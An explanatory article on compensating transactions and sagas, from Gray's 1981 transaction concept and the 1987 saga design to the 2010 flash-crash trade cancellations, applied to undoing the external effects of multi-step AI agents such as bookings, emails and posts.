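# Compensating transactions and sagas as a model for undoing what AI agents do

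## Transactions, rollback and actions that cannot be rolled back

A compensating transaction is an action that a computer system runs to counteract an earlier action that it cannot erase. For example, a shop that charges a customer twice refunds the second charge, and the customer's statement then shows both the charge and the refund. Database engineers were using the term by 1981. They later used the idea to develop the saga, a long task split into separately committed steps, each with a compensating transaction to run if needed. Since 2025, researchers have been adapting both ideas to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by operating other software. These agents send email, buy things and delete records as they work.

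Most undoing inside a database is simpler than this and leaves nothing behind. Compensation is for the cases the simpler method does not reach.

### A transfer that crashes halfway

A transaction is a group of operations that a database guarantees will either all take effect or have no effect. *Transactions*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, gives the example of a bank moving $100 from Alice's account to Bob's. The transfer takes four changes: subtract $100 from Alice's balance and from her branch's total, then add $100 to Bob's balance and to his branch's total. Without a transaction, a crash after the second change would leave Alice's account $100 short and Bob's unchanged. To prevent this, the programmer groups the four changes into a transaction by putting the command BEGIN before them and COMMIT after them. If the machine then crashes after the second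 change, the database discards the two changes already made, which restores Alice's balance.

This discarding is called rollback. The programmer can also trigger it by issuing ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT, for example if Alice's balance has dropped below zero.

When a transaction commits, its changes become permanent and visible to others. The database writes them to disk before it reports the transaction complete, so a crash just after a customer leaves the bank with cash will not lose the debit. Until the commit, everyone else who reads the database sees the old figures. A clerk who totals the branches during a transfer between two of them therefore cannot count the money as gone from one and not yet arrived at the other.

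In a variation on the manual's example, the programmer credits Bob's account but realises before committing that the money should have gone to Wally. A savepoint, a marker set earlier in the transaction, lets the programmer cancel only the credit to Bob, credit Wally instead and then commit. Bob never sees the $100 credit. If the programmer had noticed the mistake even one second after the commit, ROLLBACK could not have undone it. The money would have appeared to be Bob's, and he might have spent it.

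One common way to build rollback is to keep a log of changes. Jim Gray, an engineer at Tandem Computers, described this method in an early and influential paper, *The Transaction Concept* (1981). For each change, the system records the transaction, the object, and the object's old and new values. To undo a transaction, it restores the old values from these records. The machine may crash during the undo, so each object carries a version number that lets the system skip objects it has already restored. Gray compares the log to the ball of string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back out, but doing so did not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

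Rollback depends on hiding unfinished changes from other transactions. If a second transaction reads the $100 in Bob's account before the first one commits, spends it and commits, then undoing the first would require undoing the second, which can no longer be rolled back. Databases usually prevent this with locks. A transaction locks each record it changes, and any other transaction that needs the record waits.

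### Gray's three kinds of action

Gray sorted the things a transaction can do by what the system must be able to do about them afterwards.

- **Unprotected** actions need no undoing if the transaction fails. Writing to a temporary file is one; the leftovers harm nobody.
- **Protected** actions are those that the system can undo and must undo. Ordinary changes to a database belong here.
- **Real** actions are those that nobody can undo once they have happened. Gray's examples are operations on physical devices, namely cash dispensers and airplane wings.

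Whether an action can be rolled back does not depend on its importance. Transferring a million dollars is a protected action while its transaction is open, but dispensing a single banknote is a real action. Keeping a record does not make a real action reversible either. A log can hold the previous position of a wing flap, and the system can move the flap back, but this does not return the aircraft to where it was.

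Gray's approach to real actions is to postpone them. The system logs the intended action, finishes everything that might still fail, commits, and then carries the action out. A cash machine, for example, debits the account first and pays out last. Each postponed action has a sequence number so that a system restarting after a crash can recognise and drop duplicates. Postponement protects the customer's balance if the transaction fails before commit, but it doesn't help a customer who asked for the wrong amount, because the machine has already paid out the notes. It also works only when the rest of the transaction doesn't need the postponed action's result. A program can leave paying a hotel until the end, but it has to find out whether the hotel has a room before it can continue.

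Gray's 1981 paper lists commit as a real action, and the later work builds on this point. Once a transaction has committed, only further transactions can change its effects. In Gray's example, a firm that has underpaid an employee leaves last month's payroll as it is and runs another transaction to pay the difference. Gray calls this correction a compensating transaction.

The rule is older than Gray's account of it. When bookkeepers working in ink find a wrong entry, they leave it in place, annotate it and add a new entry that offsets it, so the books remain a full history of the business. The first business computers also preserved old records, partly by accident, because each run on punched cards or tape produced a new master file and left the old one untouched. Disks made it easy to overwrite a figure in place, and Gray wrote with some regret that the speed had seduced most designers.

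### Why one transaction seldom spans several companies

The example that gave Gray the most trouble was a travel agent, which in 1981 meant a person at a desk. A customer calls with a destination and dates, and the agent negotiates with airlines, car rental firms and hotels, collects the tickets, and bills the customer's credit card. Fairly often, the customer then cancels. To the customer the trip is one transaction, and cancelling it ought to feel like a rollback. But the airline and the hotel each committed the booking in their own database when the agent made it, and the agent cannot delete those records. The agent can only ask for a cancellation, which is a new transaction on the airline's terms.

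In principle, the airline, the hotel and the agent could have shared a single transaction from the start by using two-phase commit. A coordinator first checks whether every participating database is ready to commit, and a database that reports it is ready can no longer roll back on its own. If all are ready, the coordinator instructs them to commit; otherwise they all roll back. Gray compares this to a wedding, where the minister pronounces the couple married only after each has said "I do".

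In two-phase commit, a database that has prepared a transaction must keep its locks until it receives the final decision to commit or roll back. PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions* describes this prepared state as one that should be very short but can last longer when an external system is unavailable. Suppose an airline's database is waiting for a decision from a travel agency's server. If that server failed, the airline could neither sell the seat nor release it until someone fixed a machine the airline did not own.

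In *Data on the Outside versus Data on the Inside* (2005), Pat Helland, then at Microsoft, used shared transactions to mark the boundary between one system and another. Helland argued that holding locks while another party decides is "a serious ceding of independence" and can be devastating for the availability of the system that holds them. Helland allowed that some organisations would always be willing to share transactions, and a proposed standard for doing so existed at the time. The obstacle is therefore trust and incentive more than mathematics, because companies that deal with each other at arm's length have little reason to accept the risk.

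Transactions that span many machines are also fragile, even within one organization. Helland's later article *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* compares them to an airplane that needs all of its engines, so each added engine makes it less likely to fly. In most such systems, one failed machine stalls the commit. Google's Spanner database is an exception. The article credits it with strong guarantees at very large scale, but describes technology of that sort as out of reach for most application developers. Better technology would also not make an airline willing to let outside parties lock its seats.

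Deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds, become more common when transactions last longer. Gray estimated that the largest airlines and banks of 1981 had about 100 transactions open at any instant, each lasting a second or two. A transaction for a travel plan would stay open for days or weeks, so thousands would be open at once. The deadlock rate rises with the square of the number of transactions running at once, so a hundredfold increase would cause roughly ten thousand times as many deadlocks. Gray suggested letting a transaction hold locks only while it was making changes, and accepting that other people would see its unfinished work.

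Companies that do not share a transaction communicate by messages, and in Helland's view a sent message cannot be taken back, any more than a president can take back something said on television. *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* describes a program that sends a message during a transaction, which then aborts. The rollback erases the program's record of sending the message, but the message still arrives and somebody acts on it. The usual precaution is again Gray's postponement. The program puts the message in a queue inside its own database, and the message leaves only if the transaction commits.

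### What an AI agent changes inside and outside its workspace

In September 2026, OpenAI announced "dots," agents that schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and write code, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each agent has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 applications, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). The agent's operator can in principle restore the cloud computer to an earlier state, but most of the applications belong to someone else.

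An agent works in a loop. The language model takes in its context, which is the text of the instructions and everything that has happened so far, and generates the next step. This is often a tool call, a single request to outside software, such as a request to send an email or delete a record. The result goes into the context and the loop repeats. Many tool calls only fetch information, but others have an external effect, which is a change outside the agent's own memory and workspace.

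A small consulting firm might instruct its agent to book a trip to a client, email the client the dates, and announce the visit on the firm's public page.

| Part of the task | Inside the workspace | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Book the trip | A file comparing fares, a saved itinerary | A seat in the airline's database, a room in the hotel's, a charge on the firm's card |
| Email the client | A draft | A message in the client's mailbox, and a client who may rearrange the week around it |
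| Post the announcement | A draft and a resized photograph | A public post, and whatever readers have copied or remembered |

Now suppose the agent finishes all of this and then discovers it misread the month. Several tools let an agent return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint. The system then reverts modified files, restores deleted ones and removes new ones, cuts the context back to the same point, and adds a short note on what the agent learned from the failed attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, this beat three alternatives: carrying on from the damaged state, starting from scratch with notes, and having a second model vet each action for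 safety. The tasks came from software benchmarks, and the checks ran on the final state of a controlled environment, so the results show that rewinding helps with damage inside that environment.

AgentRewind does much less for the trip. It removes the itinerary and the drafts, and clears the wrong month from the context. The seat, the charge, the email and the post remain, because it cannot undo network requests or calls to external services. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on the security of such restores, states the same limit for checkpointing in general. Unless the inserted note mentions the bookings, the agent knows less about the state of the world than it did before the rewind. Helland's aborted transaction left its program in much the same position.

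The boundary between actions that can be rolled back and those that cannot need not be the edge of the agent's computer. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes software, describes a rewind command that restores files the agent changed with its editing tools. Rewind does not restore files that the agent changed by running a shell command, even if they are in the same folder, and it normally does not capture changes that the user or another session made. A file can be recovered if a system recorded its old contents and has permission to write them back, and the file's location is only a rough guide to whether both are true.

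*Revisable by Design* (2026) formally divides an agent's state into an epistemic part (its context and accumulated information) and a world part (the changes its actions have made to the environment). Truncating the context always rolls back the epistemic part, but only some actions' effects on the world can be rolled back. Existing systems have concentrated on the epistemic part. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability in the field and finds that undoing a committed payment or deletion is even rarer than undoing a stored fact.

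Gray's categories fit most of the trip. The fare comparison is unprotected, the checkpointed files are protected, and the sent email is real. The flight booking is harder to classify because the agent cannot roll it back, but the airline allows cancellation, perhaps for a fee and before a deadline. Gray had the same difficulty with the human travel agent and added a category for transactions nested inside a larger one. These commit on their own, and the larger transaction can later run a compensating transaction for each. For that to work, each booking has to return the name of its cancellation procedure and the details needed to run it, and the agent has to store them where a rewind will not erase them.

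## Compensation: what it restores and what it leaves behind

After a transaction commits, it can be compensated for but not rolled back. A compensation counteracts the committed action as far as the application allows and leaves the original entry in place, as in Gray's bookkeeping rule.

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey by Colombo and Pace, traces the idea of compensation back to 1973. For them, the fundamental difference between compensation and rollback is that compensation leaves evidence of the mistake.

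### Forty seats and one mistake

Suppose an airline has 40 reservations for a flight. A clerk mishears a caller and books a seat nobody wanted, bringing the total to 41. Before anyone notices, three other customers book a seat each, bringing it to 44. The clerk's booking passed every check in the database, so somebody has to discover the mistake and ask for the correction.

Subtracting one to cancel the clerk's booking gives 43, the correct count. Restoring the logged count of 40 from just before that booking would also erase the three later reservations, and the airline could then sell those customers' seats to other people.

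Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who introduced sagas in 1987, wrote that a compensating transaction undoes the original "from a semantic point of view". In their airline example, the compensating transaction releases the reserved seat, but it does not return the database to the state it was in before the reservation.

Rollback can safely restore the old value because a lock stops other transactions from changing the count until the commit. Once the lock is released, the old value is out of date as soon as anyone else books.

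Restoring a backup of the database from just before the clerk's booking would repeat the error on a larger scale. It would bring the count back to 40 but also erase every other flight's bookings since then. Colombo and Pace contrast backups, which take up a great deal of storage, with audit trails, which record the actions a system has taken. An audit trail is useful only to someone who knows how to reverse each action in it, and compensation depends on that knowledge.

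Retrying, unlike all of these, suits a task that is still worth finishing, such as a long computation that crashed near the end or a design project that holds weeks of people's work. Engineers fix the cause of the failure and carry on. The clerk's booking did not fail, so running it again would only take another unwanted seat.

### Deciding what the counteraction should be

Compensation can be as simple as subtracting one seat, but it may also include steps that don't reverse anything in the original transaction. Colombo and Pace give the example of an online bookshop that reduces its stock count, packs the books while charging the customer's card, and then books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the charge, unpacks the books and raises the stock count again. It also emails the customer to explain, although the original transaction included no email.

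A compensating action may also cost more than the original or take a different route. A bank might charge a fee for returning a transfer. A firm that ships a parcel to the wrong address has to arrange its return and then a second shipment to the right address. Sometimes the right compensation depends on how much time has passed. When a customer cancels a book order, the shop first checks whether it can still stop the shipment. If it can, it cancels the shipment, perhaps charges a fee, and notifies the customer. If it is too late, it can only send an apology. Either way the order stays in the shop's history, which is why Colombo and Pace class compensation as a way of moving forward from an error, even though cancelling looks like going back.

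Arithmetic alone can't determine how to compensate for a sale when the buyer returns the goods. The sale may have triggered an order to the supplier for replacement stock, and the shop may have added the buyer to its mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the order to the supplier, and whether to keep the buyer on the list. These are policy decisions, so someone who understands the business has to write the compensation. The original sale must also have recorded the price, date and payment method, because the compensation depends on them.

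A compensation also has to finish once it starts. An ordinary transaction can abort, but by the time a compensation runs, somebody has already decided to abandon the original, and stopping halfway would leave the data in a state that nobody chose. The system therefore has to resume or restart an interrupted compensation after a crash. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the software calls a human operator if a compensation fails.

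A half-finished compensation can also mislead whoever reads the data. If the airline frees the seat first and refunds the fare a moment later, a sales report run in between would show an empty seat with a paid fare. To prevent this, other transactions should read the data either as it was before the compensation or as it is afterwards.

### When the result matches a history without the mistake

Engineers used compensation for years before they had a precise account of what made a compensation correct. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) supplied a model that covers cases from traditional undo to special-purpose compensations that make sense only within one application.

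In this model, one transaction depends on another if it reads something the other has changed. The three later customers' bookings depend on the clerk's because each of them read a count that included the unwanted seat. The traditional way to undo the clerk's booking is a cascading abort, which would also undo these three valid bookings and anything that depended on them in turn.

Compensation is meant to leave dependent transactions in place, but sometimes a dependent transaction should be undone too. If the clerk also ordered a special meal for the passenger who doesn't exist, the airline should cancel the meal along with the seat.

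Let T be the original transaction, D the transactions that depend on it, and C the compensation. Write [T, D, C](S) for the state of the database after running T, then D, then C, starting from state S. Compensation has worked perfectly if

[T, D, C](S) = [D](S)

Korth and colleagues call the outcome of compensation atomic when the database ends up exactly as it could have if the dependent transactions had run alone. That history never took place, so nobody can look it up. Someone has to work out what the dependent transactions would have done if the mistake had not been there for them to read.

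For the flight, the left-hand side is 40 + 1 + 3 − 1 = 43 and the right-hand side is 40 + 3 = 43, so the cancellation passes.

Korth and colleagues also identified a condition that guarantees this result. It starts from a basic requirement on every compensation: if C runs straight after T and nothing has happened in between, the two must cancel out completely, so that [T, C](S) = S. The condition itself is that the operations in C commute with those in D, which means that running them in either order gives the same result. One can then move C back past the dependent transactions until it sits next to T, and the two cancel:

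[T, D, C](S) = [T, C, D](S) = [D](S)

Adding and subtracting fixed numbers commute, so the airline can subtract the unwanted seat before or after the three bookings and still reach 43. Overwriting does not commute with adding. If the airline writes back 40 and then takes three bookings, it has 43, but if it takes the bookings first, it ends with 40. The airline can therefore use the condition to tell the right correction from the wrong one without tracing what happened to each customer.

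Databases rely on the same property internally. Suppose two transactions each add a row to a table, and both add an entry to the same page of the table's index. If the first must be undone after the second has written to the page, restoring the old page would erase the second transaction's entry. Deleting only the first transaction's entry leaves the second's intact, because deleting one key commutes with inserting a different one.

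Operations that do not commute can sometimes still be compensated perfectly, provided the programmer has planned for the particular kind of dependence. Suppose a table holds fares of $100, $200 and $300, and a transaction adds a fourth fare of $1,000 by mistake. Another transaction then scans the whole table and stores the average, $400. Deleting the wrong fare leaves a stored average that matches nothing in the table. The compensation can repair it without a new scan:

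(4 × $400 − $1,000) / 3 = $200

This is exactly what the scan would have produced without the mistake. But to produce it, the compensation has to detect from the log that somebody computed an average and contain the formula for correcting one. If a clerk had copied the $400 into a letter, the formula could not correct the letter.

### The last seat

In the first example, the three later customers all got what they wanted, and would have done so without the clerk's mistake. Now suppose the aircraft has only 41 seats. The airline has 40 reservations, and the unwanted booking takes the last seat. The airline turns away the next customer who calls. An hour later it discovers the mistake and cancels the booking, which brings the count back to 40.

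Without the mistake, the customer would have had the seat. The two sides of the test now differ:

| | Reservations | Customers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake, refusal, cancellation: [T, D, C](S) | 40 | 1 |
| The customer's request alone: [D](S) | 41 | 0 |

The cancellation is the same subtraction as before, but the customer's request no longer commutes with it. The booking program adds a reservation if a seat is free and otherwise records a refusal, so the customer gets the seat only if the cancellation comes first. The guarantee for commuting operations holds only when the dependent transactions would carry out the same steps in both histories, and here the mistake changed which step the program took.

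This can happen even when the programmer correctly follows a general recipe for compensation. The recipe restores values that only the original transaction changed and leaves alone values that only the dependent transactions changed. Where both changed a value, it keeps only the dependent transactions' changes. In the example of the full flight, the recipe returns the count to 40 but leaves the refusal in place, even though somebody made that decision because of the mistake.

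Insisting on a perfect match would rule out compensation for almost any resource that can run out. Korth and colleagues therefore allow weaker standards. The designer chooses a relation R between the state that would have come about without the mistake and the state that actually did, and requires only that it hold:

[D](S) R [T, D, C](S)

If R is equality, this is the original test. An airline might instead choose the rule "if the flight would not have been overbooked without the mistake, it is not overbooked now". The last-seat cancellation satisfies that rule, since 40 reservations fit in 41 seats.

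The earlier proof still holds when R replaces one equals sign. It now requires only that running C and D in either order leads to states related by R, and it allows programs that contain conditions. In exchange, the original transaction and its compensation must each run as if no other transaction overlapped with it.

The mathematics does not help to choose R, and a carelessly chosen R can allow very bad compensations. On the first flight, writing back 40 and erasing three customers also satisfies the rule against overbooking. The airline could rule out the erasure by adding a second condition, that everyone with a valid booking keeps it, but this would still do nothing for the customer it turned away. A third condition could require that nobody loses a seat because of the airline's mistake. Subtracting one from a count cannot meet this condition, and neither can any other compensation if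 the airline recorded only how many customers it refused.

An airline with a waiting list can do better. It records the customer's name when it refuses them a seat, then offers the free seat to the first person on the list after the cancellation. The airline has to set this up before the mistake happens. Even then, the offer comes too late for a customer who has bought a ticket elsewhere.

### The trades cancelled after the flash crash

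Compensation can also harm people who got exactly what they asked for and made plans based on it. Stock exchanges faced this problem during the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. One stock opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40.

Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the remedy to a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). Exchange rules already allowed "clearly erroneous" trades to be cancelled. After the close, exchange officials agreed on a common standard for cancelling any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. They cancelled trades in 326 securities. More than 20,000 orders were cancelled, according to FOW's *Big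 E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official findings.

For someone who had sold at a penny, the cancellation was close to a perfect undo, but it could work out quite differently for the buyer. Suppose a share last traded at $40 before 2:40, and an investor's automatic order then sells 1,000 shares to a trader at $10. A few minutes later, as the price recovers, the trader sells the shares to a pension fund at $38 and expects a profit of $28,000. The exchange cancels the first trade because it was 75% below the $40 reference price, but lets the second stand because it was only 5% below.

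The trader now owes the pension fund 1,000 shares and has none. Buying them at $40 each costs $40,000, but the fund is paying $38,000. The trader loses $2,000 on two trades that were both valid when they happened.

In Korth and colleagues' terms, the second sale depends on the first. The final result differs from that of a history without the first sale, because the trader would have had no cheap shares to resell. Cancelling the second sale too, a cascading abort, would spare the trader but take the shares from the pension fund, which might have sold something else to pay for them. Once other people have made trades that depend on a mistaken one, any correction leaves someone with a loss.

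The 60% threshold was the exchanges' version of R, and it led to very different outcomes for people in nearly the same position. An investor who sold the $40 share at $15 got it back, but one who sold at $17, 57.5% below the reference price, did not. FOW reports that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. A lower threshold would have helped more of those sellers but also cancelled more purchases that buyers had already relied on. Because the exchanges settled on the figure only after the close, nobody trading at 2:50 could have known whether a trade would be cancelled under it.

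That uncertainty may have affected the crash itself. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published joint findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. During the crash, some firms' automated systems shut down, and their traders had to decide what to do next. In FOW's account of the findings, the traders considered, among other things, whether exchanges might cancel their trades. A firm that could be left with only one half of a pair of trades has a reason to stop buying, and the market was already short of buyers. The traders also worried about faulty price data, their risk limits and their losses for the day, so the findings do not show how much the prospect of cancellation contributed.

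By the time Schapiro testified two weeks later, the exchanges had proposed a pause rule to prevent such trades. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved more than 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause across all markets for five minutes.

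## Sagas: running a long task as steps that can each be compensated

A trip booking can fail when some companies have committed their part and others have not. A saga handles this by pairing each separately committed step with its own compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem designed the method in *Sagas* (1987) for long tasks inside a database. Engineers have since adopted it for tasks that span many databases with different owners.

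### Transactions that last for days

Garcia-Molina and Salem wrote about transactions that run for hours or days, such as one that produces a bank's monthly statements or processes an insurance claim. Some take that long because they use many records, and others because they wait for a person to type something. A long transaction's locks can delay shorter transactions for as long as it runs.

Long transactions also fail more often. In an analysis by Gray that the paper cites, deadlock frequency rises with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling the records makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent. A crash is more likely to hit a transaction that runs all day than one that lasts a second, and the rollback then discards the whole day's work. A better locking scheme would not solve this, because as long as the task has to take effect all at once, anyone who needs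 its records must wait for it to commit.

Many tasks don't have to take effect all at once. Suppose a customer is reserving seats on five flights and stops to think after each one. Once the customer has a seat on the first flight, the airline has no reason to stop other people from booking it, so the reservation can commit immediately. The customer only needs to be sure that a crash won't leave them with three seats out of five. Office procedures work the same way. Processing a purchase order means updating the stock records, notifying the accountants and printing a shipping order, and the warehouse stays open while this paperwork is completed.

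### The guarantee, and a trip that costs $80

Call the steps of a saga T1, T2, …, Tn, and their compensations C1, C2 and so on. The last step needs no compensation, because once it commits the task is complete and there is nothing left to abandon. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run. Either the task finishes:

T1, T2, …, Tn

or it stops after some number of steps j, which is less than n, and the system compensates for those steps in reverse order:

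T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

A saga runs its compensations in reverse order because later steps often build on earlier ones. If a travel site creates a record for a trip and then attaches a hotel booking to it, the site should cancel the booking before it deletes the record.

Suppose booking a trip takes three steps: a $400 flight, a $300 hotel and a hire car. The flight and hotel bookings commit, but the hire company has no cars left. The airline charges $50 to cancel and the hotel charges $30.

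| Step | What happens | Change for the customer | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | The airline sells the seat | −$400 | −$400 |
| T2 | The hotel sells the room | −$300 | −$700 |
| T3 | The hire company has no car | $0 | −$700 |
| C2 | The hotel cancels and keeps $30 | +$270 | −$430 |
| C1 | The airline cancels and keeps $50 | +$350 | −$80 |

The guarantee allows the sequence T1, T2, C2, C1. Both compensations succeeded and the saga's final status is "compensated", but the customer has paid $80 and has no trip. The guarantee covers which transactions will run, but how much they restore depends on the airline's and the hotel's cancellation terms. It also doesn't settle who should bear the $80. A travel agency could pay it, but only if someone had written that payment into the compensations.

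### Recovering backward from the log

To keep this guarantee through a crash, the system records each saga command in a log before acting on it. The log shows when the saga began and when each step began and ended. When a step ends, the system also records the name of its compensation and the details the compensation will need, such as a booking reference.

Suppose the program cancels the trip halfway through T3. The system first logs that decision, in case the machine crashes before the undo is finished. It then rolls back T3 in the ordinary way, since T3 has not committed. Next it looks up C2 and C1 in the log and runs each as a new transaction. When C1 commits, the saga is over. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this backward recovery.

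After a crash, the system searches the log for sagas with a recorded start but no recorded end. For each one, it finds the last committed step that has not been compensated, then compensates for that step and all those before it.

After a crash, a system can compensate for a step only if the compensating program has survived. Rollback doesn't have this requirement, because a database can restore an old balance from its log even if it has lost the program that changed the balance. To cancel a hotel room, however, the system has to run the cancellation program. Garcia-Molina and Salem offer two ways to preserve saga programs. Operators can keep backup copies, as they do for the database software itself, or the system can store the programs as data inside the database. In the second arrangement, T1 stores the code for every later step and compensation, and C1 deletes it. The system can also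 store each compensation separately, as long as it does so before the matching step commits.

*AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment without this precaution. The researchers wrote a trip-booking program as a cloud function, a short program that a provider runs on request. One version was a conventional saga, with the compensations in the same function as the bookings. They then made the outside services fail one at a time. When a service refused a request, the function cancelled the earlier bookings in reverse order, though it could not take back a confirmation email it had already sent. When the researchers killed the function during a call, it cancelled nothing, because the compensation code stopped running too.

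Heisterberg and colleagues then moved the log and the compensations outside the function and held back the email until everything else had succeeded. None of the failures they tested left behind a booking, payment or email. The outside services were simulated, so the result does not cover a real hotel that refuses to cancel, but it does show that where the compensation code runs can matter as much as what it does. Writing that code by hand lengthened the simpler version of the program from 43 lines to 74.

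### Recovering forward from a save-point

After a crash, the system may do better to continue the task than to undo it, for example if the customer still wants the trip and the hire company still has cars. To continue, it needs a save-point, which in a saga is a checkpoint of the program's state between two steps.

Suppose the system takes a save-point after T2, commits T3, and crashes during T4. After restarting, it rolls back T4 and runs C3, which brings the task back to the save-point. It then runs T3 again and continues, so the history is T1, T2, T3, C3, T3, T4 and so on. If T3 reserved a hotel room, the hotel would receive a booking, a cancellation and a second booking, and might charge for the cancellation.

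If the system takes a save-point before every step, then after a crash it only has to roll back the interrupted step and try it again. If the program also cannot abandon the saga, nobody needs to write compensations. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this pure forward recovery, and their example is a bank that pays interest into each account. A failure on one account does not affect the others, and the bank never wants to cancel the whole run.

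Pure forward recovery works only if every step will eventually succeed if retried enough times. Interest payments meet that condition, but the trip needs compensations because asking again for a hire car will not produce one.

### Steps that nothing can compensate, and compensations that fail

Garcia-Molina and Salem conceded that some steps, such as firing a missile, may have no compensation. They suggested following a mistaken letter with a second one explaining the problem, and asking the bank to stop payment on a printed cheque. They would have preferred to avoid compensating for such actions, but argued that running the whole task as one long transaction might hurt database performance so much that a programmer had no choice but to split it into steps. Better performance matters more to the database's owner than to the person who received the first letter.

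A compensation can also fail because it contains a mistake or looks for a file that no longer exists. Running it again would probably produce the same error, so the saga is stuck, unable to finish or cancel. One remedy is to write an alternative routine in advance that reaches the same result by a different method. The other is to have a programmer repair the compensation so that the system can rerun it and continue. Garcia-Molina and Salem call the second remedy "definitely not an elegant solution, but it is a practical one". They point out that a stuck saga holds no locks, so other users can keep working during the repair.

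However, if the hotel's cancellation, C2, gets stuck, strict reverse order also holds up C1, so the customer has to wait for the $350 refund from the airline. Temporal's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for programmers who write sagas today, recommends retrying a failing compensation generously and, if it still fails, recording the failure, continuing with the remaining compensations and alerting a person. The customer then gets the airline refund promptly, but the saga can end with the flight cancelled and the hotel still booked, which the 1987 guarantee ruled out.

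Such endings happen in practice. Oxide, which makes cloud computers, uses sagas to manage its customers' virtual machines, and reports that a saga can end half-finished. Sometimes this wastes only a little capacity, but at worst, several copies of the same virtual machine run at once.

Oxide also has a saga that can't return to its starting point even when it works correctly. Deleting a disk takes several steps, some of which destroy the storage behind it. If a later step fails, the disk is no longer healthy, so the compensation marks it as "faulted". A user can ask to delete a faulted disk, which starts the saga again. In a related case, the first step of a saga had no compensation and stopped the user from starting the saga again. When a later step failed, the user could neither recover the resource nor finish deleting it. In such cases, Oxide's engineers now aim only to ensure that somebody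 can run the saga again, no matter where it stopped.

### Coordinating companies and choosing a pivot

When a saga spans several companies, no single database holds its log. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes two ways to run a saga without such a database. In the first, a central program called an orchestrator, or coordinator, tells each service what to do, stores the results, and runs the compensations if something fails. In the second, the services react to each other's messages without a central program. This suits short tasks, but as a task grows, programmers find it hard to work out which service responds to which message. For the trip, the natural coordinator is the travel agency's server.

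The main advantage of sagas over two-phase commit is that no company has to hold locks while it waits for the others. Sagas can also be quicker. For an online checkout with separate order, stock and payment services, *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) counts four time slots for two-phase commit and two for a saga.

Each step in the 1987 design was a database transaction, so a step that failed left nothing behind. But a step that calls outside services can fail after doing part of its work. In Oxide's system, a step's compensation does not run if the step fails, so if a step tries to book five rooms and fails on the fourth, three rooms stay booked. Oxide's engineers deal with this by attaching the compensation to the previous step. Temporal recommends registering each compensation before its step starts, which has the same effect. The compensation must then work correctly even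 if there is nothing to cancel or it runs more than once.

Later researchers also put the steps in a fixed order. Frank (2000), in *Integrity Problems in Distributed Accounting Systems with Semantic ACID Properties*, describes a model with three types of step:

- **Compensable** steps run first. If anything goes wrong at this stage, the system compensates for them and the saga ends.
- The **pivot** is the point of no return. If it fails, the system compensates for everything before it. Once it commits, the saga can only go forward.
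- **Retriable** steps run last. The programmer designs them so that they will eventually succeed, and the system repeats each one until it does.

Frank's example is a transfer between accounts at two locations. The withdrawal is the pivot, and it can fail for lack of money. The deposit is retriable, so it will eventually go through. If the bank made the deposit first, the recipient could spend the money before the bank discovered that the payer didn't have it.

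A step that may fail and cannot be compensated has to be the pivot, so a saga can have only one such step. Suppose the trip includes a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket, and either could sell out. Whichever the agency buys first, it may then fail to get the other. Changing the order doesn't remove that risk, but the agency could ask one of the sellers to hold a ticket.

The trip shows why the step that is hardest to undo should come last. Suppose the hire company lets customers cancel free of charge. In the original order of flight, hotel and car, the customer can lose up to $80. If the agency books the car first, then the hotel, then the flight, the customer loses nothing if the car or hotel is unavailable. The worst case is a full flight, which costs the customer $30 for cancelling the hotel. The difference is much larger if the airline gives no refunds. The customer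 would then lose $430 in the original order if no car is available, but still at most $30 in the new order.

This ordering limits the worst loss but does not always minimize the average loss. Suppose the flight, with its $50 cancellation fee, is full 5% of the time and the hotel is full 2% of the time. Once the agency has a car, booking the hotel before the flight loses an average of $1.47 per attempt (98% × 5% × $30). Booking the flight before the hotel loses an average of $0.95 (95% × 2% × $50), because the step more likely to fail comes when there is less to cancel. Leaving the flight until last also gives other customers more time to take the remaining seats.

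The agency can postpone the confirmation email until the flight commits, as Gray advised for real actions, and then send it as a retriable step. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, lists sending an email or a payout before the pivot as a standard design error. If the saga fails after the email goes out, the customer has a confirmation for a trip that doesn't exist.

### When others act on half-finished work

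A saga commits each step separately, so it gives up isolation, the property that hides a transaction's unfinished changes from everyone else. While the agency looks for a car, its flight booking can take the last seat from another customer, as the clerk's mistaken booking did. There is no fixed limit on the time between two steps. Oxide warns its programmers that the software running a saga could crash and stay down for days while somebody investigates, so anything a step checked earlier may no longer be true.

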